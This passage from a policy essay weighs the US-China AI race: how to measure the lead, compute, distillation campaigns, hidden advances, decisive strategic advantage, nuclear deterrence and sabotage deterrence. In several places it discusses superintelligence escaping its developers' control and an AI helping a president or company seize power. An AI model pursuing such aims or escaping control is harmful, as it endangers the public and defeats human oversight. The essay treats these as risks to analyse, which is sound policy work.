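| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, all fields | GPT-5.2 | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, hacking only | Opus 4.6 | about 4 |

CAISI's figure for V4 is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it included private ones that developers could not have trained their models on. In one of these, PortBench, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On three public mathematics contests, V4 was never more than three points behind. But CAISI's figure also depends on choices it made, such as giving each of the five fields equal weight.

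Kimi K3 caused the widest disagreement. It beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests published by its maker, Moonshot, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up, while the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

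Government testers were less impressed. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute, set K3 to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, K3 achieved the most serious kind of break-in on none of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on about 20. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, reads the assessment as putting K3 about six months behind in hacking. That figure is preliminary and covers only one skill, and K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark. But Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that the model as a whole was also six months behind.

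Mowshowitz added that the months are "denser now", which is a problem for any estimate of the lead in months. If American progress has doubled in speed, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a six-month lead now represents as much progress as a year's lead did before. In Epoch's May comparison, the open-weight models were four months behind, but the capability gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. China can therefore be fewer months behind the United States without being any closer in capability.

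### Scores, chips and sales

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a gap of 2.7 percent in April 2026. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, down from 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of around 3 percent. Seven weeks later, Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

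A percentage like this means little without the list of tests behind it. CAISI's results for V4 and GPT-5.5 show a gap of 3 percent on a mathematics contest but 34 points on PortBench. As models improve, more tests become easy for all of them, so the gap can appear to close even if it has not.

The United States has a far larger lead in compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based largely on customs records, that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The estimate has three weaknesses.

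- Smuggled chips are hard to count. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought China between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one of Nvidia's H100 chips provides.) The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of everything China had.
- Owners are not always users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that most frontier developers rent their chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount that Chinese companies could be renting at anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The high figure is more than four times what China seems to own.
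- A national total doesn't show how much one project can use. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, written before 2026, estimated that OpenAI had 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. If Beijing pooled half of China's 10 percent, a single project would have about as much as the low estimate for OpenAI.

Epoch estimated in October 2026 that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. But revenue understates how much people use Chinese models, because companies can run open-weight models without paying the developer and Chinese developers charge less. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reported in August that Chinese laboratories were winning customers around the world on price, though American models were still better. Revenue from chatbots and coding tools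 also excludes AI in factories, where China has an advantage in robots.

The right measure of the American lead depends on what one fears. Private tests are the best guide to what a Chinese model could do today, while compute is a better guide to how many experiments China can run next year. Sales and adoption matter more for economic power. For the choice between racing and pacing, the most relevant figure is probably CAISI's, which suggests a lead of roughly six to eight months in publicly released models as of mid-2026.

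### Whether the lead would last

China is unlikely to match American compute soon with its own chips. Huawei's output is already tiny beside Nvidia's. AI chips need a special fast memory, and China makes little of it. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output could be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028, and that it would reach only about 11 percent even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could supply that year.

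The American lead in compute will last only as long as Washington chooses to keep it, because US policy could erode it faster than Chinese engineering could. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could make until 2028 or 2029.

The lead in models is easier to lose, because a follower can learn from the leader's products. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies listed the models each company had targeted and explained how the company disguised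 its requests. The companies sent millions of requests through many accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop.

Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves U.S. Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that the agencies alleged DeepSeek had used distillation to create training data for R1, and that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the agencies also thought the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. China rejected the accusations. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that American companies had lobbied Washington instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

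As early as 2024, Microsoft researchers saw people who appeared to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI, Just Security notes. American companies have tried to stop the practice, but Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that they had mixed success in detecting and preventing misuse. Strict checks also make a product harder for honest customers to use.

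Distillation helps explain why Chinese models stay close behind, though nobody has shown how far behind they would be without it. Kratsios argued in April that models built this way rest on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese models should fall further behind as American companies get better at blocking distillation. If they keep pace anyway, Chinese researchers are better than Kratsios implied.

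The advisory is also mildly reassuring for someone who fears a hidden Chinese breakthrough. A company that learns from American models can get close to them, but copying alone will not put it far ahead. It would need its own methods for that, and a company that had them would have less reason to spend money disguising millions of requests to Claude.

Theft of a model's weights would be worse than distillation, which produces only an imitation. The thief would have the whole model and could remove its safeguards, and the victim, still holding its own copy, might not notice. The Justice Department has prosecuted a former Google engineer for passing AI secrets to two Chinese companies, but those secrets concerned data centers and chips, not weights. A thief would also need enough chips to run the model and enough skill to improve it, or it would start falling behind again. A theft could therefore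 erase the American lead suddenly without putting China ahead for long, unless the stolen model was already good enough to speed up AI research.

Followers can also learn just from seeing that something works. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first model that reasoned at length before answering, and hid most of the reasoning from users. DeepSeek previewed a similar model two months later. DeepSeek had probably started work before OpenAI's release, but OpenAI's success showed that the approach was worth the money. By this argument, a leader that speeds up also speeds up its followers, because each new model gives them a better model to learn from and a clearer goal.

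Since 2023, Chinese models have stayed a few months behind while American progress sped up, which fits this argument. It also fits a simpler explanation, that China's researchers are good enough to keep up on their own. The argument weakens if American companies use their best models internally and release them late or not at all, because outsiders can't distill a model they can't access. An American company that wanted to lengthen the lead might therefore do better to keep its progress secret than to speed up, though secrecy would give Beijing more reason for alarm.

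### What a rival could hide

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the capacity of a site in Inner Mongolia from satellite pictures, cooling equipment and company statements. The site has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100 chips, and its computers use 170 megawatts. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

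Smuggling also leaves traces in trade data. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch thinks smuggled chips could account for the difference.

It is much harder to see from outside what the chips are doing. Epoch roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations. If Horinger's chips ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, a common rate for Nvidia chips, they could do that much work in about a month. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking took about a sixteenth as much, or roughly what 2,000 H100s can do in two months. A satellite cannot distinguish such a run from an ordinary month of answering customers' questions. An intelligence agency can find where a large project might be under way, but it needs spies, intercepted messages or talkative employees to learn whether one is.

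People who know a secret can leak it. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, discusses the company's computing resources and Huawei's systems in detail. A better algorithm is easier to protect, since a few researchers can develop it on ordinary hardware and describe it in a few pages. A company would still have to test it at scale, and the more people and chips it used, the harder the work would be to keep secret.

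An unreleased model is the most plausible hidden advance. *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, a forum post, argues that if AI can speed up AI research, the best model inside each company matters more than the best one on sale. Release dates give some idea of how far ahead a hidden model could be. If the best Chinese model comes out six months after an equally good American one, and American companies typically hold a model back for two months, a Chinese company would have to hold its model back for more than eight months to have built it first.

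Chinese developers have strong reasons not to wait that long. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes how they compete with dozens of strong laboratories at home. A good release also helps them raise money. Many publish their models' weights, so CAISI could download GLM-5.2 and test it on its own servers. But a secret government project might never release anything, so the calculation would not apply to it. Such a project would need good researchers and a great many chips, and it would probably have to take both from companies whose progress outsiders can follow.

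A large hidden Chinese lead is therefore unlikely but not impossible. A smaller surprise is much easier to imagine, such as a model several months better than anything China has released, or a new method that a company is still testing. Such a model might only match the best American models, but it would upset any plan that assumed a comfortable American lead.

### What American intelligence can see

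Intelligence agencies keep most of their work on tracking foreign AI secret. The CIA set up a mission center for technology in 2021. CAISI's tasks include assessing rivals' AI systems, how widely other countries adopt them and the state of international competition, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses it. Kratsios promised in April that the government would share with American companies what it learns about distillation campaigns. In the same month the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned of AI able to cripple governments and businesses, writing that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026).

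The government also has large gaps in its knowledge. The House Intelligence Committee concluded in 2020 that US intelligence agencies had not adapted well enough to China's rise. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because the data are opaque, and they left China out of a chart of planned clusters. Their figures come from public data, and the intelligence agencies presumably know more. But ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington cannot know how China uses American compute unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

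Rented compute is the strangest gap, because American companies own most of the chips and know who pays for them. A reporting rule could close much of that gap without espionage. It would not reveal what customers do with the chips, and some customers would hide behind shell companies, but it would replace an estimate that runs from 670,000 to 9 million with one that planners could use.

Even with better funding, CAISI's tests could show only what Chinese companies have released. A government that relies on them will learn of a hidden model only when its owner chooses to reveal it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends tracking the inputs to AGI as well as the performance of finished systems. It also warns that AGI's arrival may be neither a single event nor visible from outside. Even its builders might disagree about whether they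 had achieved it.

### What China is trying to build

A hidden crash program is more likely if Chinese leaders want one. The CNAS study considers four interpretations of China's approach and finds that it is a messy, still-developing mix of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for Chinese AI developers that it is for Silicon Valley, and may never be.

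Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy, told a House committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, while Chinese policymakers and most of the industry care more about making AI efficient, getting people to use it and putting it into machines. The main targets in the Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 are for adoption, including more than 70 percent penetration of smart devices and AI agents by 2027.

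Some Chinese companies do have larger ambitions. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that AGI was only a beginning and that the goal was superintelligence, with AI that improves itself as the last stage on the way. His speech was partly advertising, because Alibaba is a listed company and sells the cloud services that such a plan would require. But it shows that recursive self-improvement is a familiar idea in Chinese industry, so American planners should not assume that China would overlook it.

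Chan attributes China's priorities partly to a shortage of compute and capital, so they are a poor guide to what China would do if the shortage ended. A government that lacks the means for a giant training run has good reason to praise efficiency. If Washington sold China millions of advanced chips, or if American companies showed that AI had begun to improve itself quickly, Beijing could change course within months. China's present aims are therefore a reason to think a crash program is less likely today, but they are little help in predicting whether there will be one in 2028.

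### Signs of a hidden advance

An observer outside the intelligence agencies could watch for several things. These should raise one's estimate that China is hiding a major advance:

- Several leading laboratories stop releasing their best models, or release weaker ones, while they go on hiring and buying chips.
- Chips and power from many companies flow into one project that has no obvious customers.
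- Well-known researchers stop publishing and leave their companies at about the same time.
- A Chinese model matches the American frontier on private tests, even though its developer had little chance to distill American models.
- Attacks or scientific results appear that no known Chinese model could have produced.

The estimate should fall if Chinese models keep trailing by the same margin on private tests, if the largest known clusters are being used to serve customers, or if Chinese companies continue to distill American models and complain about chips. Complaints are weaker evidence than the other signs, because a company that wants export controls lifted would complain even if it had enough chips.

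The missile gap is a warning against confusing what a rival could build with what it is building. A new data center in Inner Mongolia shows that China can do more computing, but most AI chips everywhere are used for ordinary work. Readers can also count one piece of evidence twice. Bloomberg's analysts were the source for both the 6 percent gap reported in July and Semafor's story in August, so the two reports confirmed each other less than they seemed to. And Americans who assume China shares Silicon Valley's goals may interpret any large Chinese project as an attempt at AGI.

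Silence is the hardest sign to interpret because it can have ordinary causes. Alibaba offered its Qwen3-Max model only as an online service in 2025, which a company might do simply to earn more money. A sign is evidence of a hidden advance only if it is more likely with one than without one. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a hidden advance at 5 percent, and a leading laboratory then stops publishing. If laboratories stop publishing 60 percent of the time when there is a hidden advance and 30 percent of the time when there isn't, the chance rises to just under 10 percent. The analyst has good reason to look more closely, but it is still about nine times as likely that there is no hidden advance.

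## What the first country to build superintelligence would gain

The case for racing depends largely on what the winner would gain. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, even a small chance of China building it first might justify great risks. Those risks would be foolish if the winner would gain only a few years of better weapons and faster growth.

The larger prize is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He meant enough superiority, in technology and otherwise, to achieve complete world domination. Bostrom thought the United States might have had such an advantage, or been able to get one, during its nuclear monopoly after 1945. It did not conquer the Soviet Union, so a country can hold such an advantage without using it, though its rivals cannot count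 on that.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives two conditions for superintelligence to be decisive in war. The leader's capability must jump too quickly for rivals to keep up or intervene, and it must defeat existing deterrents, above all nuclear weapons.

### Pulling ahead of rivals

Recursive self-improvement is the most plausible way for a short lead to become a huge one. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) uses "intelligence recursion" for its extreme form, in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own. The paper quotes Sam Altman on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year, or even in a month. A six-month lead would equal five years of research at the old pace if a decade's work took a year, and sixty years if it took a month.

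The follower would also speed up once its own AI could do the research, and might still be only six months behind. The leader's advantage therefore depends on what it could do in those six months. It could launch a cyberattack from data centers it already had, but new weapons would take longer. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that there will almost always be a delay between when an AI thinks of a weapon and when anyone can use it. Engineers have to design it, factories have to make it, and armed forces have to learn to fight with it. Each stage involves thousands of decisions by people and organizations that want different things.

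Suppose a new weapon takes two years to build and deploy, and the rival is six months behind. The rival has 18 months to work on a response before the weapon enters service. If the response also takes two years, the rival is exposed for six months. Better robots and factories could speed up both the weapon and the response, but the leader gains a decisive advantage only if it can do something irreversible while the rival is exposed.

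The follower could also steal the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China very likely could if it wanted to. In April 2025 they also doubted that a sudden jump would happen, because China had stayed about six months behind while AI advanced at a manageable pace. The pace has picked up since then, but one company doubling its speed is still far short of a decade of research in a year.

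### Defeating nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed country deters attack because it can retaliate even after an enemy strikes first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable victory would have to be before a first strike was worth attempting:

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the cost of mounting the attack. Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike has a 50 percent chance of success, victory must be worth at least 102. At 90 percent the figure falls to about 12, and at 99 percent to about 2. AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting without making it certain to succeed.

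The paper argues that an AGI race lacks this restraint, because the country that finished second could not retaliate. But that assumes AGI would overcome nuclear weapons, which Fearon disputes. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons at almost the same moment, and could never rehearse the whole operation. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 hidden weapons would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. Even at 99.9 percent, there would be almost a one in ten chance that at least one weapon survived, which would be enough to destroy a city.

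This calculation assumes that each weapon's survival is independent of the others', but a cyberattack on the command system might disable the whole arsenal at once. Fearon replies that countries can isolate these systems more rigorously from outside networks and protect messages with printed tables of random codes. An attack on communications would probably disrupt them only temporarily, so the attacker would still need to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

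Near-perfect missile defense would not be enough either, because an opponent could use decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or hide small nuclear bombs inside the defender's territory in advance. Drug smugglers regularly get past border guards, and Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could control people's minds.

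Faster research could still weaken deterrents that countries now take for granted. Missile submarines, for example, are valuable because they are hard to find. OpenAI describes a world in which, from 2030, AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The field would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines had gone on its first deployment. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines to Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters.

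Fearon's argument is strongest on how confident an attacker could be. A president would have to risk American cities on an untested plan, and a superintelligence could not remove that uncertainty just by predicting success. His argument is weaker on timing, because the delays that slow an attacker also slow a defender who has to move submarines or build decoys. But nuclear-armed countries don't need AGI to take many of these precautions, so they can start now.

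Those precautions carry their own risks. Russia's worries about American missile defense seem to have contributed to its development of Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Hidden bombs and weapons that launch without further orders would preserve deterrence but cause more accidents.

### What a smaller advantage would be worth

If nuclear deterrence survives, economic and military superiority matters less than it did before 1945. North Korea has 7 percent of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet Fearon considers it quite secure against invasion. He compares conflicts between major powers before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the outcome also depends on which side cares more about the dispute. An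 American AI that doubled the US economy would not make the United States care more about Taiwan than China does.

CNAS identifies five ways in which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

- It could increase economic growth and productive capacity.
- It could give a country more influence over the information that people around the world receive.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
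- Its developers could lose control of it, or it could pursue the wrong aims on a large scale.
- It could have further political effects at home and abroad.

Losing control of superintelligence would harm the first country to build it, and the political effects could also harm that country. CNAS recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society, because the technology could damage social cohesion.

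The study concludes that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant. The country would have to use it for valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes it might find no workable way to turn the technology into power. Two of the recommendations suggest different views of whether a country that builds AGI second could recover. CNAS wants the United States to prepare to copy or steal AGI if China builds it first, which assumes that a latecomer can recover. It also wants officials to rehearse when and how they might stop China from building AGI, which makes more sense if a latecomer might not.

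Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) that the United States and China are competing separately over frontier models, compute, the worldwide spread of each country's technology, and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons, rather than racing to a single finish line. The United States could lead in the most advanced services while China sold cheaper systems around the world and put AI into more machines, an outcome Kahl calls "asymmetric" bipolarity. In his view, spreading good AI through an economy could matter more than building the best model first.

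Research on earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, supports this view. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe which suggests that a country can stay competitive without being at the forefront of such a technology. Fearon similarly suspects that the largest military gains will go to the country that uses AGI to make its defense industry more efficient, and that this will depend more on government and society than on the AI.

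The main reply to Kahl's argument is that AI might recursively improve itself. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's view that a temporary lead in AI "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A country that had spent years installing older models in its factories might then find that its rival had something vastly better. But a country would still need factories to build what a superintelligence designed. If China had more factories and robots and stole the designs, it might put them to use sooner than the country that invented them. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether ideas or production would limit progress.

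A country could gain a good deal in war without threatening its rival's nuclear deterrent. Fearon gives the example of a Chinese attack on Taiwan in which AI helps find and destroy American forces in the opening hours. He guesses that better targeting would generally favor defenders, since attackers have to cross open ground, but the United States would need to make its forces harder to find. Having the best model would not be enough. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) suggest in a RAND report that the American military might also have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI's potential. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out that even extraordinary weapons would not remove the limits on what a powerful state could achieve politically.

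### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing extremely dangerous. The United States would have to get past three dangers in turn.

The leading country would first have to avoid or survive a war. If superintelligence would put China at America's mercy, Chinese leaders would have reason to attack the project before it succeeded. They could hack or bomb data centers and chip factories and hope that Washington would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. American advocates have given them cause for concern. In 2024 Amodei called on democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and hoped for an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet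 Union collapsed.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war, and they find fault with each:

1. China might not realize what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either.
2. The United States might keep its progress secret. This would be very hard with a project that needed so much power, equipment and staff.
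3. China might expect to win. But it would expect this only in a very close race, which would leave no lead to spend on safety.

Better security wouldn't solve the problem. It might stop Chinese spies from stealing research that would let China keep up, but China would then have more reason to attack.

A project that avoided war might still lose control of its AI. A system that could defeat the strongest armies would threaten its builders just as much if they could not control it. Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control is also more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct. Such an advantage requires AI to improve extremely quickly, so developers would have little time to find new methods of control when the old ones stopped working.

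If the United States built superintelligence first and kept it under control, it could defeat Chinese authoritarianism but still lose its own democracy. The company, official or agency in charge would have the same overwhelming superiority over other Americans that the country had over its rivals. Someone who plans a coup today needs soldiers to obey, and soldiers can refuse an illegal order. An AI might not refuse unless its designers had made it put the constitution above its operator's instructions. Designing such a system would take public debate and political oversight, but a race would push the work into secrecy and leave less time for it.

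This is a powerful objection to anyone who thinks superintelligence could defeat China but treats the dangers of building it as minor, though some of its steps are weaker than others. Katzke and Futerman are too quick to dismiss the possibility that China does not yet see the stakes. An American government might race now in case China recognized them later, although that would be a better reason to race quietly than to race publicly. A sudden leap in American AI could also leave China no time to attack, so it would have to strike early, when it had the least evidence that the project would succeed.

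Someone could also accept that all three dangers are real and still think a Chinese victory would be worse. Katzke and Futerman reply that both countries would prefer mutual restraint, which makes the situation a trust dilemma. Whether they are right depends on how each government ranks the outcomes, which can't be inferred from the dangers alone.

### Would a rival really attack?

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also warn of three dangers, but their list is slightly different: losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They mention that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home, but do not count this among their three main risks.

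They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack to prevent superintelligence. Politicians may dismiss the idea as science fiction, sabotage might fail to stop the program, and a government seems very unlikely to risk nuclear war over research that looks harmless. An attack would be more likely if the AI being developed were visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take that risk again to avoid a decisive disadvantage.

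Rendall and colleagues also describe how a race could lead to war without a deliberate attack on an AI project. A country that was losing ground might let computers make nuclear decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system. AI is harder to count than missiles, so two governments could both overestimate their strength and expect to win. A race would also make the existing dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from there.

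Katzke and Futerman ask what rational governments would do if they believed in a decisive advantage, whereas Rendall and colleagues describe actual governments. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not clearly seem to be racing, and they fear that American talk of a race could start one. The papers' disagreement about preventive war is therefore partly about how much governments already believe in a decisive advantage. Governments' doubts may keep the peace for now, but each impressive new model weakens those doubts.

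Katzke and Futerman want a treaty against superintelligence projects, which they argue would need data centers large enough for other countries to detect. Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions could last forever, because better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in shared safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could similarly benefit both countries, since neither wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence.

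Sharing safety research without helping a rival would be harder with AI than with nuclear weapons. A method that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, whereas a lock on a bomb does not make the bomb more powerful. For example, training models on human feedback began partly as safety research and then helped turn them into popular products. Governments could more safely share ways of detecting when a model is deceptive or containing a dangerous one, though even these might make a rival confident enough to go faster.

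### Deterrence by sabotage

Some people think the threat of attack could prevent a race, not just make one dangerous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the project looked like a bid for dominance. If every government knew this, each would have a reason to hold back. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

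A government trying to stop a rival's AI project would begin with spying and warnings. If those failed, it could secretly sabotage the project, then launch open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centers. The clearest trigger would be an intelligence recursion, in which a huge number of AI systems began designing their successors without people. Countries would discuss their limits in advance, avoid fortifying their data centers so heavily that they alarmed others, and gradually replace spying with inspections.

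MAIM is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, however, countries threaten to disable a project before it succeeds rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore think it can work even if nobody knows who carried out the sabotage. They want it to last only until governments can establish something more stable.

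Critics have raised several objections:

- **Unclear limits.** Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a country can approach superintelligence in many small steps. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can work. No one has shut down the American power grid to find out how large a cyberattack would bring a nuclear response.
- **Too little time.** David Abecassis argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years.
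- **Weak incentives.** Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a country loses its program whether it stops voluntarily or suffers sabotage, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still make racing slower and more expensive.
- **Doubtful threats.** The victim could rebuild or spread its computing across many sites. It could also retaliate. In 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.
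- **The need for shared beliefs.** *Against racing to AGI* argues that MAIM would work only if the main governments already believed in it. Progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary.

Unclear limits became a more serious problem in 2026, when AI seems to have sped up Anthropic's research while people still directed it. A country waiting for an obvious switch from assistance to full automation might wait too long, and would probably need a spy inside the company to notice the switch at all.

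Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many of their critics are really objecting to races to superintelligence, which would be volatile with or without MAIM. They are right that a race could provoke sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But this makes MAIM more convincing as a forecast of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep them calm. MAIM also conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to secure the American laboratories first, because under MAIM, China could see a project that it could neither inspect nor sabotage as a bid for dominance.

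### If the advantage is large but not decisive

Given Fearon's arguments, a large advantage seems more likely than a decisive one, provided that nuclear-armed countries keep their weapons safe from a first strike. No one can rule out a decisive advantage, because a superintelligence might find a weakness that people have missed. An advantage that was large but not decisive would change some parts of the debate far more than others.

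The argument for racing regardless of the risk would be much weaker if the United States could still rely on its nuclear weapons, because China could not conquer it even by building superintelligence first. Americans might lose markets, influence and perhaps a war over Taiwan. Those possible losses would justify competing hard, but not accepting a substantial chance of losing control of AI, since the country could recover from coming second.

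China would also have less reason to attack an American project, and sabotage would be harder to justify as self-defense. A government would hardly risk nuclear war to slow a rival's economic growth, though it might still sabotage a project it expected to get out of control. But leaders act on what they believe about AI, as Karl Mueller emphasizes in the same collection as Fearon's chapter. If American officials promised total dominance and Beijing believed them, the danger of war would remain even if dominance was impossible.

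Losing control of an AI would still be dangerous. More gradual progress would give developers longer to notice problems, which might make an accident less likely. But an AI could cause a catastrophe without being able to disarm China, for example by attacking infrastructure or helping to make a biological weapon. Nuclear deterrence would not help much, because an AI has no cities or population to threaten.

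The danger to democracy would shrink least. Although nuclear weapons can protect China from whoever controls an American superintelligence, they offer Americans no such protection. An AI too weak to overcome a foreign nuclear arsenal could still be strong enough to help a president or a company take control of the United States.

Supporters of racing can still argue that even a 5 percent chance of permanent Chinese dominance is too much to accept. But they then have to count the risks of racing in the cases where superintelligence would be decisive. In those cases, China would have the most reason to attack an American project, and Americans would have the most to lose if the project's AI escaped control.

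## Comparing racing and pausing with a payoff model

Whether racing is worth the risk depends on how a government values winning, losing and catastrophe, and on what it expects its rival to do. Game theorists analyze such decisions with a payoff table, which lists what each side gets from every combination of choices. Filling in the table requires stating how much worse one outcome is than another, which people in this debate often leave vague.

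### Two games that look alike

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and holding back. Each government ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). In these tables the American rank comes first. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States gets a higher payoff by racing, whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although both would get 3 if they both held back.

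This is a trust dilemma:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only the top two ranks have changed places, so each country now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone. Mutual restraint is therefore stable, because neither country could do better by changing only its own choice. Unfortunately, a mutual race is stable for the same reason.

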